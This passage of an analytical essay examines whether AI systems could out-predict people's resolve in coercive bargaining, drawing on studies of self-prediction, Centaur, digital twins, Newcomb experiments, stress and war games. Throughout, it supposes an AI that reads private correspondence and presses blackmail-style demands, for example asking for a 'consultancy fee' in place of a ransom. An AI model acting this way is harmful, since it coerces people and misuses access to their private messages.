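Nixon's act could work only as long as the Soviets didn't see his papers. In March 1969 Kissinger wrote to Nixon that they must make the Soviets worry that the two men might "get out of control". An AI that handled the president's correspondence would have read the plan. Even without such access, it could look for signs of an act by comparing someone's behavior during bargaining to their behavior when nothing is at stake.

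The table applies the rule from the modified demand game to four people. The probabilities are invented, and the AI knows them.

| Person | Chance of refusing if pressed | Chance of lashing out if left alone | Chance of refusal needed to deter the AI | Does the AI press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sane, but pretending to be mad | 5% | 0% | 20% | Yes |
| Erratic about everything | 50% | 40% | 52% | Yes |
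| Loses their temper only when pressed | 50% | 0% | 20% | No |
| Stubborn on this one point | 95% | 0% | 20% | No |

To deal with an erratic person, the AI only needs to know how likely each reaction is and how its own actions change those odds. It may also see causes that other people miss. A person's seemingly random rages may follow bad nights or arguments at home, and an AI that has noticed this can make its demand on a good day.

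People who really are stubborn on one point no longer have to make a show of it. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver doesn't need to throw whisky bottles out of the window to look drunk if the AI already predicts that he will drive straight on. Stubborn people can also behave normally in public, which avoids the domestic damage that Schwartz found.

People who refuse demands out of anger may also escape McManus's commitment problem. A human opponent who sees a furious refusal may fear that the person will do something worse. A good predictor can tell that she will only refuse this demand, so it has no reason to attack her first. If McManus's explanation is right, some leaders suffer from a reputation for madness because others can't tell limited stubbornness from general aggression. The AI could tell the difference, so those leaders would avoid that harm, but leaders who really are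 aggressive would not.

The drawback is that the AI can also predict exactly where the stubbornness ends. Suppose a company director would never pay a ransom but would pay the same sum as a "consultancy fee". A human blackmailer who has heard that she is stubborn about ransoms might leave her alone, but an AI that predicts her well would ask for a consultancy fee.

Some findings about human audiences probably don't carry over to an AI. McManus cites experiments in which negotiators who showed anger or swung between moods won concessions. If the other side conceded out of discomfort, or because it was guessing at the angry person's limits, an AI with a better estimate of those limits would have no need to do the same. It would respond to anger only as evidence of what the person will do. It might learn nothing from an outburst by someone who shouts every week, but a great deal if the person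 is usually calm.

An AI that estimates risks well may also be less prone to the illusion of control. In the crises Sechser and Fuhrmann studied, leaders seldom worried about an accidental war, so their opponents gained little leverage by creating a risk of one. An AI that assessed the risk correctly might back down sooner than those leaders did.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises, provides a little direct evidence of how AI systems reason in such contests. Without being explicitly told to, the models predicted their opponents' actions and assessed their own credibility and skill as forecasters. Nuclear superiority gave no leverage to a side that was unwilling to use it, which suggests that the models judged an opponent by its willingness to act rather than by its arsenal. But conflict sometimes sped up when both sides were highly credible.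 A simulation like this can't show how well a model would detect a human pretending to be mad, but a model trained on the work of Schelling and Kahn will at least have encountered descriptions of the tactic.

### Could a pose still fool it?

The AI may still lack information about a person, as human experts do. The political scientist Seden Akcinaroglu told DW that it is "extremely challenging" to verify whether Trump's threats are empty. If an AI could observe only public behaviour, someone who pretended convincingly to be irrational might fool it too.

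In the demand game, someone who acts irrationally only has to persuade the AI that there is a 20 per cent chance they will refuse. Suppose 5 per cent of people would refuse at any cost, and all of them behave wildly. If the AI can't tell them from imitators, it should leave every wild person alone as long as no more than about 21 per cent of the others copy them. If more do, the chance that a wild person will refuse falls below 20 per cent, and the AI should press them all, including those who really would refuse.

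Now suppose 10 per cent of the others pretend and the AI classifies wild people correctly nine times in ten. It presses everyone it takes for a fake, so nine in ten pretenders lose their protection. It also presses one in ten of the people who will really refuse, and both sides lose 16 each time. The few pretenders it misses are safer than before, because 83 per cent of the people who still look genuine to the AI are genuine. Pretending can therefore work against a good predictor, but pretenders can't count on being in the tenth that the AI misclassifies.

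They also have trouble finding out how convincing they are. A person can rehearse an act in front of friends, who will react much as a human opponent would. It is harder to guess which habits or old messages an AI will use to judge them, especially if it notices things about them that they have never noticed.

The AI can also test them by starting with a small demand that a real madman would answer with a disproportionate outburst. A pretender who wants to keep up the act must then cause the damage and bear her share of it. If she does, the AI learns that she will act irrationally when she loses little by it, which is only weak evidence about what she will do when she would lose 16.

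## Do machines predict people better than people predict themselves?

The argument so far has assumed that the AI predicts a person better than the person does. Psychologists have good evidence that people overrate their own good behaviour. There is much less evidence that machines can predict a particular individual, and in one direct comparison, which used film ratings, the individuals did better than the machines.

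### How well people predict themselves

Before a charity flower sale, the psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students whether they would buy a daffodil and whether their fellow students would. They asked similar questions about voting in a US presidential election and cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) reports the results.

| Act | Said they would do it | Predicted rate for peers | Did it |
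|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Vote | 90% | 67% | 61% |

Out of 100 students, 83 expected to buy a daffodil and 43 bought one. If every buyer had expected to buy, then about half of the 83 were right, as were all 17 who expected not to buy. So at most 60 students predicted their own behavior correctly. A stranger who guessed that nobody would buy a daffodil would have been right about 57 of them.

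Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, trace part of the error to people's unwillingness to apply base rates, meaning how often people in general do something, to themselves. Their participants readily used base rates when predicting others.

People also underrate how much their circumstances affect them. In another experiment that Dunning describes, students predicted whether they would help pick up a spilled jigsaw puzzle if they were alone or in a group of three. They put their own chance of helping at about 90 per cent in both cases, but expected 72 per cent of other students to help when alone and 50 per cent in a group. When the researchers staged the accident, 50 per cent helped when alone and 23 per cent in a group. The students overestimated how many people would help, but they predicted roughly how much being in a group would change other people's behaviour.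 They failed to see that it would change their own. Someone who vows to refuse an AI's demands could easily underrate the effect of their circumstances in the same way.

This overconfidence can also put people off getting help. Dunning describes a study in which researchers offered people a service that would monitor their spending and send them savings tips. Participants expected the service to make almost no difference to whether they kept to their budgets, because they thought that depended on their own intentions. But those randomly assigned to it were about 11 per cent more likely to succeed. A person who is just as sure of their own resolve may see no point in Schelling's bets and forfeits.

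Most of these studies are about acts that people would be proud of. Standing up to a threat is presumably such an act, although nobody in the studies had to do it. The error also varies between cultures. At a summer school on Mallorca, British children gave away far fewer sweets than they had predicted, while Spanish children gave away about as many as predicted. Some errors have little to do with pride. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people used AI on 47 per cent of a mix of simple and harder tasks, compared with a predicted 33 per cent.

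### Do other people know better?

Even if too many students say they will vote, their predictions can be useful if those who say yes are much more likely to vote than the rest. Dunning reports that people have less of an advantage here than one might expect. In one of the voting studies, people's predictions of their own voting had a correlation of 0.51 with what they did, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was 0.48 for predictions by strangers who had seen only five pieces of information about a person's view of the election.

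Those who know a person well can predict some things about that person more accurately than the person can. Roommates and parents, for example, were more accurate than students themselves about how long the students' romances would last. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire argues that people know their inner states best, such as how anxious they are, while others who know them well are better judges of their visible behaviour. Vazire and Carlson (2011), in *Others Sometimes Know Us Better Than We Know Ourselves*, add that others have the greatest advantage in judging very desirable or undesirable traits, where people have most reason to deceive themselves.

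Refusing a demand is visible behaviour, and bravery is a desirable trait, so under this model a well-informed outsider should predict a refusal better than the person would. But the person may know better than anyone how frightened they will feel, because fear is internal. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008), Vazire and Mehl tested self-ratings and other people's ratings against daily behaviour. They concluded that accuracy varied with the behaviour, and that people and those who rated them often each knew something the other didn't.

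Outsiders who know very little about a person can also be too optimistic. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, studied 6,150 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. In each market, a user had asked about their own future, with questions like "Will I go to the gym three times this week?" The answer was yes 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied. In markets about outside events, the gap was 0.9 points. Traders who had dealt with the person before did no better than strangers. Much of the late correction in prices came from the person, whose own orders supplied 38 per cent of the price movement towards the eventual outcome. People who opened markets on outside events supplied 9 per cent.

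Chen and colleagues also tried to correct the later prices for the optimism they had measured in earlier markets, but this improved the forecasts by only 1.5 per cent. The main problem was that the prices didn't separate the people who would succeed from those who would fail, and lowering all the prices a little doesn't change that. Similarly, an AI that knows people overrate their resolve can't tell who will follow through until it also knows something about the individual.

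### How Centaur predicts choices

The best-known attempt to predict human behaviour with a language model is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They took Llama 3.1, a general language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments.

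Psych-101 records each person's session as a plain English transcript, with the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. Centaur was trained to predict only the choices in these transcripts. It reads the transcript up to a given choice and assigns a probability to each option, so it can use the person's earlier choices in the same experiment.

Researchers score such a model by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice a person made, so lower scores are better and zero would mean being certain and right every time. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) rebuilt Centaur and measured an average score of 0.524 over 38 tasks, for people whose data the model had not seen in training. This score corresponds to a typical probability of about 59 per cent for the option that the person chose.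 The share of choices that Centaur would guess correctly can be higher, since a model that gave 59 per cent to the chosen option every time would always guess correctly.

Binz and colleagues found that Centaur beat the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. Oh and Gobet show that Centaur's size explains little of this advantage. They trained fourteen smaller models on the same data, and one with only 0.6 billion parameters could match the full Centaur. Training raised the typical probability that this small model gave to people's actual choices from 48 to 59 per cent.

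The models' scores are so close together that they may have reached a limit. People choose partly at random, and no forecaster can predict that part. If this randomness sets the limit, a much more capable AI would not do much better on these tasks. But Oh and Gobet can't rule out that the limit comes from the training method instead.

Critics have asked whether Centaur uses the content of the experiments at all. Xie and Zhu, and separately Liu and Ding, reported that it kept most of its accuracy when they deleted the instructions or left only the person's earlier choices. Someone who has pressed the left button nine times will often press it again, and a model can learn this without any information about what the button does. Oh and Gobet point out that each of these studies covered only four experiments. In a larger set of experiments, they replaced the details of what people saw and the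 feedback they got with placeholders. Their own models lost about three quarters of what they had learned from training and fell below chance, so those models must have been using the details.

Researchers also dispute what this accuracy means. Centaur's developers presented it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, but *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical objections to that claim. Oh and Gobet agree that these models explain nothing about how people reach their choices. But an AI predicting whether somebody will pay a ransom doesn't need a theory of cognition, provided its forecasts remain accurate in situations its training didn't cover.

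### From button presses to a single refusal

These models are weaker at forecasting behavior in new situations. All fourteen of Oh and Gobet's models beat the best model that had no such training on experiments like those in their training data, but only three did so on eighteen new experiments. Larger models did clearly better on the new experiments, with no sign that the gains from size were leveling off, so scale may help most with the kind of forecast that matters for a vow.

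Centaur has had some success outside psychology. In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) gave it the material from nine studies of how programmers read code. Centaur predicted the programmers' answers more closely than the original Llama model did, and it depended less on each person's earlier answers. However, judging whether code is readable is a calm task with little at stake.

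A session in Psych-101 contains about 180 choices on average, so by the end a model has data on how the participant handled the same problem many times. But few people have faced even one serious threat from a party able to carry it out. To predict how someone would respond to such a threat, an AI has to rely on their behavior in other situations, such as a dispute with an aggressive landlord, and nobody has measured how accurate those predictions are.

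A more capable AI doesn't necessarily predict people better. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tests models both on performing psychological tasks and on predicting how humans perform them. One task asks people to sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Among the seven open models tested under the standard settings, the one that sorted most accurately predicted human choices worse than random guessing among the four options. Minitaur, a small relative of Centaur, predicted them best, but it gave the human's choice a typical probability of only 26 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. On another task, in which people weigh up options with several features, Minitaur did worse than guessing, while a general-purpose Claude model reached about 81 per cent.

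The training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant may make it worse at predicting people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people, and its title gives the main result. If that holds for forecasts of individuals, an assistant could predict the person chatting with it less accurately than the raw model it was made from. A company that wanted good forecasts could keep a raw model for that purpose.

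### Digital twins of particular people

A machine can forecast populations very well without knowing anything about any individual in them. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop and uses no interviews or individual records. It correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups in opinion surveys 84 per cent of the time. This would help an AI decide whether to threaten a million people at once, but it would not help much with a particular person unless that person is typical of their group.

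Researchers try to forecast individuals by building "digital twins". They give a language model a large amount of information about a real person and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published a data set for building twins, *Twin-2K-500*, with the answers of more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions each. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) built each twin from about 128,000 characters of a person's answers, then asked the twin and the person the same new questions.

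The fairest way to judge a twin is against the person's own consistency. People who take a survey twice change some of their answers, and a twin can hardly be expected to match them better than they match themselves. According to *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, twins built from interviews matched people's answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, 85 per cent as well as people matched their own. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, such a twin would match 68 per cent of their answers.

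Much of a digital twin's accuracy may not come from capturing the individual. If nine people in ten give the same answer to a question, a twin that always gives that answer will be right nine times in ten without any information about the person it represents. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) checked for this by having models fill in personality questionnaires on behalf of real people, using text those people had written. Low average error was poor evidence that a model had captured the individual. In many cases, the models' answers stayed close to what they would have predicted for anybody. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may do better, but they would need to be tested the same way.

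*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that human answers are noisy and depend on context, which limits how well any digital twin can match them. Researchers can measure the noise in survey answers by asking the same questions again. They can't do this with a person's first response to blackmail, because the second time the person has already been through it. So even if a twin predicted that response correctly, it would be hard to tell whether it modeled the person well or was right by chance.

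### The person against the machine

These studies test either people's predictions of themselves or a machine's predictions of them, so they can't show which are more accurate. That comparison requires both predictions of the same later event. One recent study collected both for film ratings.

From March 2023 to May 2024, the non-commercial film recommendation site MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) took 551 of these guesses that the member had followed with a real rating at least a day later, and compared each with the site's own prediction and with those of recommenders they trained on up to 33 million ratings. These recommenders also used all the ratings the member had given before the guess. The strongest recommender combined several machine forecasts with other facts about the film and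 the member.

| Forecaster | Correlation with the later rating | Average error, in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Strongest trained recommender | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| MovieLens's own prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

The members clearly led in correlation and average error, but their lead over the trained recommenders in ordering films could be due to chance. The machines matched or beat the members on old films that a great many people had rated.

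Members might have adjusted their ratings to match their guesses. Chen and colleagues checked this using films that members had rated at least a month before reporting them as unseen, having presumably forgotten them. The guesses had a correlation of 0.67 with those old ratings, which they can't have influenced. A harder problem is that members later rated only about 2 per cent of the films they had guessed about, and people mostly watch what they expect to like.

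This result doesn't show that people would also beat an AI at predicting their own refusals. Enjoying a film is an inner reaction, which people are best placed to judge in themselves, according to Vazire's model. People also have little reason to fool themselves about whether they will like a comedy, but most would like to think they are brave. The recommenders also had far less information than an AI that reads someone's correspondence. For example, a member might have told a friend that a film's trailer was dreadful, but no recommender in the study had access to that conversation.

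*Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items in the prediction of repetition of self-harm* followed patients to see who would harm themselves again. The best items from existing risk scales, combined, predicted this no better than the patients' or the clinicians' own assessments did. This is some evidence that formulas don't always predict people better than people predict themselves when the stakes are high, though the study involved questionnaires and not AI.

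No published study appears to compare an AI's forecast with a person's own on whether that person will later refuse a serious threat or keep a promise that is hard to keep, although the question depends on this comparison. This is partly because researchers can't ethically blackmail people. In a milder experiment, volunteers could stake some of their own money on a month-long promise and estimate how likely they were to keep it, while an AI with access to their messages made its own forecast. For now, the premise that AI predicts people's commitments better than they do is plausible but untested. It is also unknown whether its forecasts would reach the 80 per cent accuracy at which resolute people begin to do better than bluffers in the demand game.

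Even if an AI doesn't predict a person better than they predict themselves, it can use their forecast as well as its own. When Chen and colleagues added the members' guesses to all the data the machines had, the mean squared error fell by 26 per cent. In a separate analysis, the members' guesses and one recommender's predictions each contained information that the other lacked. Someone bargaining with an AI won't volunteer an honest guess about when they will give in. But if they have already messaged a friend that they would probably pay, an AI with access to their messages can combine that guess with the base rates that Epley and Dunning found people leave out.

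### Newcomb's problem

People may also change what they do because they think an AI has predicted it. Philosophers have argued about such cases since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb. In the puzzle, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A very good predictor has already forecast your choice. It put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

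Causal decision theory favours taking both boxes, because the million is already there or it isn't, and taking the open box adds $1,000 either way. Evidential decision theory favours taking only the closed box, or "one-boxing", because people who do that nearly always find the million. If the predictor is right with probability p, one-boxers get $1,000,000p on average and two-boxers get $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − p), so one-boxers do better on average whenever p is above 50.05 per cent.

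Newcomb's problem resembles a version of Kavka's toxin puzzle in which a perfect predictor decides who gets paid. In both, the money goes to people who will later pass up a sure gain, even though doing so can no longer affect whether they are paid. However, the toxin drinker already knows whether they have been paid when they choose, while Newcomb's chooser doesn't know what is in the closed box.

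In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested 1,305 people on Newcomb's problem, using real money in most of the studies. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an "AI system" had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. The researchers didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was. It made no real predictions, and in the first study its "prediction" was always that the participant would take only Box B.

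In that first study, 41 of 100 participants took only Box B. Another 100 were told that a random wheel had decided what was in the box, and 26 of them took only Box B. These 26 had nothing to gain by it, so some of the one-boxing in both groups probably comes from confusion or a dislike of seeming greedy. The gap was wider in a second study of 601 people, where 42 to 45 per cent one-boxed with the AI and about 15 per cent did with a random generator. Chatting first with a bot that claimed to know what participants would do next made no difference. Across the two studies, the AI framing multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39.

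This cost the participants money. If the AI had predicted one-boxing for everybody, each one-boxer would have left with $3 instead of the $4 they could have had by taking both boxes. If it had predicted two-boxing for everybody, each would have left with nothing instead of $1. Naito and Shirado put the loss in average earnings at between 10.7 and 42.9 per cent, depending on which prediction the AI made.

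The researchers attribute the result to a shift towards evidential reasoning, but participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy fit this explanation only loosely. If the AI is right with probability p, one-boxers get 3p on average and two-boxers get 4 − 3p, so one-boxing pays more only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. Participants put its accuracy at about 62 or 63 per cent on average, which is too low to justify one-boxing even for someone who reasons evidentially. One-boxers and two-boxers also gave similar estimates. Many one-boxers may have felt that it was safer to act in line with a prediction, without working out whether they would gain from it. Neither belief in free will nor belief in determinism made a difference. People who knew more about AI were more likely to one-box, so ignorance of the technology is not a good explanation for one-boxing.

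In a third study, people were no more likely to one-box when the predictor was an AI than when it was a human expert. The 303 participants read stories with the same structure as Newcomb's problem. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, based on a prediction of whether you will keep interviewing elsewhere, and you have to decide whether to accept another interview. Participants made the choice equivalent to one-boxing 10.6 per cent of the time with no predictor, 26.7 per cent with an AI and 36.6 per cent with a human expert.

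In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and learned the result of each. For about half of them, the AI always predicted two-boxing, so Box B was always empty and one-boxers got nothing. One-boxing became less common, but 30.6 per cent still did it in the fifth round, twice the rate with the random generator in the earlier study. Naito and Shirado describe this as persistence after five failed predictions, but participants had seen only four results by their fifth choice, and the prediction had failed only in the rounds in which they one-boxed. The AI also appeared to become more accurate, because people gave up a choice that never paid. Its hit rate across both groups rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although its predictions never changed.

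The AI in these experiments couldn't predict anything, so they measure the effect of believing that it could. Like Halpern and Pass's translucent players, someone with this belief may stay resolved until the AI makes its demand. Naito and Shirado never asked anyone to choose with Box B open, which would be closer to the position of someone who has already received a demand.

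## Are people easier to predict, and to move, under pressure?

People usually make commitments when they are calm and have to keep them in a crisis. Pressure might make people fall back on a few fixed responses, and an AI that had learned those responses could predict their behavior better than on an ordinary day. Or pressure might make people erratic and harder to predict.

In the demand game, erratic behaviour helps people who would otherwise give in. Suppose someone who would certainly yield when calm sometimes acts at random under pressure, and stands firm in half of those cases. If she acts at random more than 40 per cent of the time, she stands firm more than 20 per cent of the time, and the AI no longer gains by pressing her. Someone who would certainly stand firm when calm loses little by becoming erratic, because even if she always acted at random she would refuse half the time,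 which is still enough to deter the AI. But a person who becomes erratic under pressure is harder to trust with a promise, because an AI that relies on the promise loses whenever she breaks it.

### Stress and habit

The psychologists Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf published the best-known experiments on stress and habit in 2009 and 2010. Participants learned that choosing one symbol often brought chocolate milk and another often brought orange juice. They then ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full, which should have made the matching drink less appealing. Some participants also held a hand in ice water while an experimenter watched and filmed them, either before the learning or after the meal. Unstressed participants then chose the symbol for the matching drink less often, but stressed participants kept choosing it.

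The effect was large. Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023), in *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, report effect sizes of 0.20 in the first experiment and 0.23 in the second, so it accounted for about a fifth of the variation that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained. But when they repeated the experiments exactly, with 80 and 95 people, even the unstressed participants kept choosing the food they were full of. Stress could not make them any less flexible, so the replications neither confirm nor refute the original result.

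Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, used a different test on 129 people. They put half of them under stress, then trained everyone over 784 trials to press a particular key for each of eight pictures. In the final task, the trained key was sometimes wrong. The training made people slower and more prone to errors in those cases, but affected stressed and unstressed people about equally. The data favoured no difference over some difference by about five to one. Zwosta and colleagues point out that Schwabe and Wolf's effect appeared only in the first few trials after training, and that some later researchers found it only in people with poor working memory or a strong hormonal reaction to stress.

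An AI therefore can't count on stress to make people fall back on their habits. Even if it could, those habits would not always lead them to give in. Someone who has hung up on every pushy salesman for twenty years has a habit of refusing, and stress might strengthen it.

### Stress in games of strategy

The best evidence that stress makes people more predictable is *Stress Induces Contextual Blindness in Lotteries and Coordination Games* (Brocas, Carrillo and Kendall, 2017). In each of 48 rounds, 143 people divided 100 tokens between a safe option and a risky one. In some rounds, the risky option was a lottery with known odds. In others, it paid off more often if a partner also took risks, as in Stag Hunt, or less often if the partner did, as in Hawk-Dove (also called Chicken). About half of the participants had first gone through the ice-water procedure.

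Among the stressed participants, choices in each of the three tasks (the lotteries, Stag Hunt and Chicken) predicted choices in the other two, and each link was strong enough that it would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Among the unstressed participants, there was only a weak link between the lotteries and Stag Hunt, and no significant link between Chicken and either of them. About half of the stressed group kept a large and similar share of their tokens safe in all three tasks. Brocas and colleagues conclude that stressed people overlook the differences between situations, which makes them easier to predict.

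This could matter a lot to an AI that has never seen a person face a serious threat and has to extrapolate from other behaviour. If people under stress treat Chicken like a lottery, the AI may be able to predict how they would play it from their record with investments and insurance. But the evidence is a single experiment in which participants earned $31 on average. The stressed group also had a longer session, because the other participants had no task in place of the ice water.

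A larger experiment found almost no effect of stress on average behaviour. Veszteg, Yamakawa and colleagues (2021), in *Acute stress does not affect economic behavior in the experimental laboratory*, studied 192 students in Tokyo. The stressed group each gave a speech to an expressionless committee and then counted down from a four-digit number in steps of 17, starting again after every mistake. In the games that followed, stress had no significant effect on how strategically they reasoned, how generous or cooperative they were, or whether they would pay to destroy other people's earnings. One further analysis suggested that stress made men more willing to take risks.

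Veszteg and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which stressed men reasoned less strategically. It had only 60 participants, and the difference appeared only in the fourth round, after the researchers had dropped six of them.

The Tokyo result does not contradict Brocas and colleagues, because a group's average can stay the same while each member becomes more consistent from one task to the next. An AI needs that consistency to predict an individual.

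Few of these experiments involve refusing something at one's own expense. An exception is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. In a study that Veszteg and colleagues summarise, stressed women seemed less likely to reject a man's offer, even an unfair one, while stress made no difference to men. If stress makes some people less likely to refuse, it would be useful for an AI to know which people. But rejecting an unfair offer in a laboratory is very different from defying a threat.

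### Deciding against the clock

Time pressure seems to make simple choices more regular. In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* (Wu, Schulz and colleagues, 2022), 99 people chose repeatedly among four options that paid different amounts. In some rounds they had only 400 milliseconds for each choice. In those rounds their choices were less varied, the odds that they would repeat the previous choice were 40 per cent higher, and whether they repeated it depended less on how well it had just paid. An AI could exploit this when people make fast, repeated decisions, but the finding is less relevant when they have days to decide, as they might with a ransom demand.

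Chess provides evidence about harder decisions made by experts. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, analysed more than 215,000 moves by professionals. Players with less time left were less likely to find the move that a chess engine rated best. In rapid games, they were about half a percentage point more likely to find it for each extra minute they had left. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), another chess study, found that when short of time, stronger players departed less from the engine's choices than weaker players did.

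These studies measure how good the moves were, not how predictable they were. A player in time trouble might play badly but predictably, making the same mistake every time. Sunde and colleagues also found that players' quick moves were better on average than their slower ones, perhaps because players think longer about difficult positions. Similarly, someone who vowed to reject a demand at once but takes three hours to answer may be revealing that they find the decision difficult.

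Time pressure does not seem to change people's honesty much. *Does the truth come naturally?* (2016) reported that it made people more honest in games where they could gain by deceiving someone. But *On the heterogeneity of people's (dis)honest behavior along two dimensions* (2017) found no significant difference. In that study, 82.3 per cent of people were honest under time pressure and 84.1 per cent without it, although those under pressure decided in about half the time.

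### Promises for large sums

Laboratories rarely offer enough money to test a promise properly, but the British television show "Golden Balls" did. At the end of each episode, two contestants talked and then secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) reports an average jackpot of over $20,000. Contestants chose to split about 53 per cent of the time, so someone who guessed "split" for everybody would have been right only slightly more often than by chance.

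Contestants' statements before choosing were a better clue. In *Malleable Lies*, Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019) sorted these statements by whether they were explicit and whether they were conditional. "I will split" is explicit and unconditional. "I'll split if you do" is conditional, and "I'm not the sort of person who steals" only implies a promise. Contestants who made conditional or implicit statements were less likely to split. Turmunkh and colleagues suggest that people dislike lying, so those who mean to steal prefer words they can later interpret as true.

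Plainer promises are more often kept, and an AI that has read many negotiations could learn to notice this. It could then treat "I can't see myself ever paying" as weaker than "I won't pay", even if the speaker doesn't know that they have left themselves room to pay. But the evidence shows only a correlation, so making someone speak plainly might not make them more reliable. Once contestants know about the pattern, those who plan to steal also have a reason to speak plainly.

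*How Lies Induced Cooperation in "Golden Balls"* (Brams and Mor, 2019) analyses how one contestant's bluff brought about cooperation. He announced that he would certainly steal and would share the money after the show, which left his opponent with nothing to gain by stealing too. The opponent gave in and split, and the contestant split as well. The bluff worked because the opponent could not tell that he was lying. A selfish opponent who could predict him would have known that he was going to split, and would have stolen the whole jackpot.

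### Would people carry out a threat?

Evidence on whether people carry out ruinous threats comes mainly from war games, in which players act as a government in an invented crisis. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) examines the records of games that senior American officials played during the Cold War. The players chose not to launch nuclear weapons and discussed their decisions afterwards, so the records also show their reasons.

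Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, reports how often each reason came up in the 26 games, played from 1958 to 1972. Players mentioned fear of retaliation in twelve games, doubts about the military usefulness of nuclear weapons in nine, and concern for reputation in eight. They raised ethical objections in three games and the danger of setting a precedent in one. The designers of one game had tried to make small nuclear weapons look attractive and fairly safe to use, but the players still did not see how using them would deter further attacks.

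If real leaders reason like this, an AI that assumed a nuclear threat was a bluff would usually be right, even if it knew nothing about the particular leader. The games don't quite test this, though, because a player who declines to launch may never have threatened to. Ludvik also notes that the published descriptions of most scenarios are only a few words long, so it is hard to tell whether anyone had much reason to launch. He considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications of the players' reasons debatable. Players in a war game also know that nobody will die.

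How people behave in these games depends on who is playing. Ludvik reports that the officials were much more cautious than students who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. In the early 1950s, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, ran games with its own staff. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. An AI that had learned from one of these groups would have misjudged the other.

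Pauly and McDermott argue that individuals differ as well. When two nuclear powers keep raising the risk of war, as in Schelling's example of rocking a boat, the leader who tolerates more risk can keep going until the other gives in. They think Khrushchev was less willing than Kennedy to risk escalation over Cuba in 1962. Leaders also differ in how well they recognise and control their own anger, humiliation or desire for revenge.

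An AI with a leader's private messages might learn a good deal about their temper and appetite for risk. But Pauly and McDermott expect emotions to produce tipping points, so that a leader's behaviour hardly changes until one event brings a sudden, much larger shift. Years of calm messages may not show where that point is, and the leader may not know either. Pauly and McDermott quote the political scientist Robert Jervis, who thought that decision makers could never be sure how they would react if nuclear bombs went off.

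Pauly and McDermott support their theory with historical examples but do not measure how much leaders differ. There is little to measure, because no two states have ever fought a nuclear war. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that this is why researchers rely so heavily on games. The games may mislead, however. *Politically unthinkable* asks why nuclear weapons are used in planners' scenarios but have not been used in war since 1945, and argues that scenarios should include the political obstacles leaders face in real crises.

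### Language models and people in simulated crises

Researchers have started to give language models the same simulated crises as human players. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, respond to a fictional confrontation between the United States and China. They also asked three OpenAI models to simulate such teams as accurately as possible. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models were no better at simulating the teams.

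These figures compare how often whole groups chose an action, which is easier to predict than what one team will do. The models did badly with individual character, and an AI with that weakness can't tell resolute people from bluffers. When Lamparth and colleagues described all the players as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, the simulated teams did not behave significantly differently.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, against groups of students in four scenarios. The models picked the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second, after the crisis had developed. Each decision had between three and six options, so random guessing would have matched the students between 17 and 33 per cent of the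 time.

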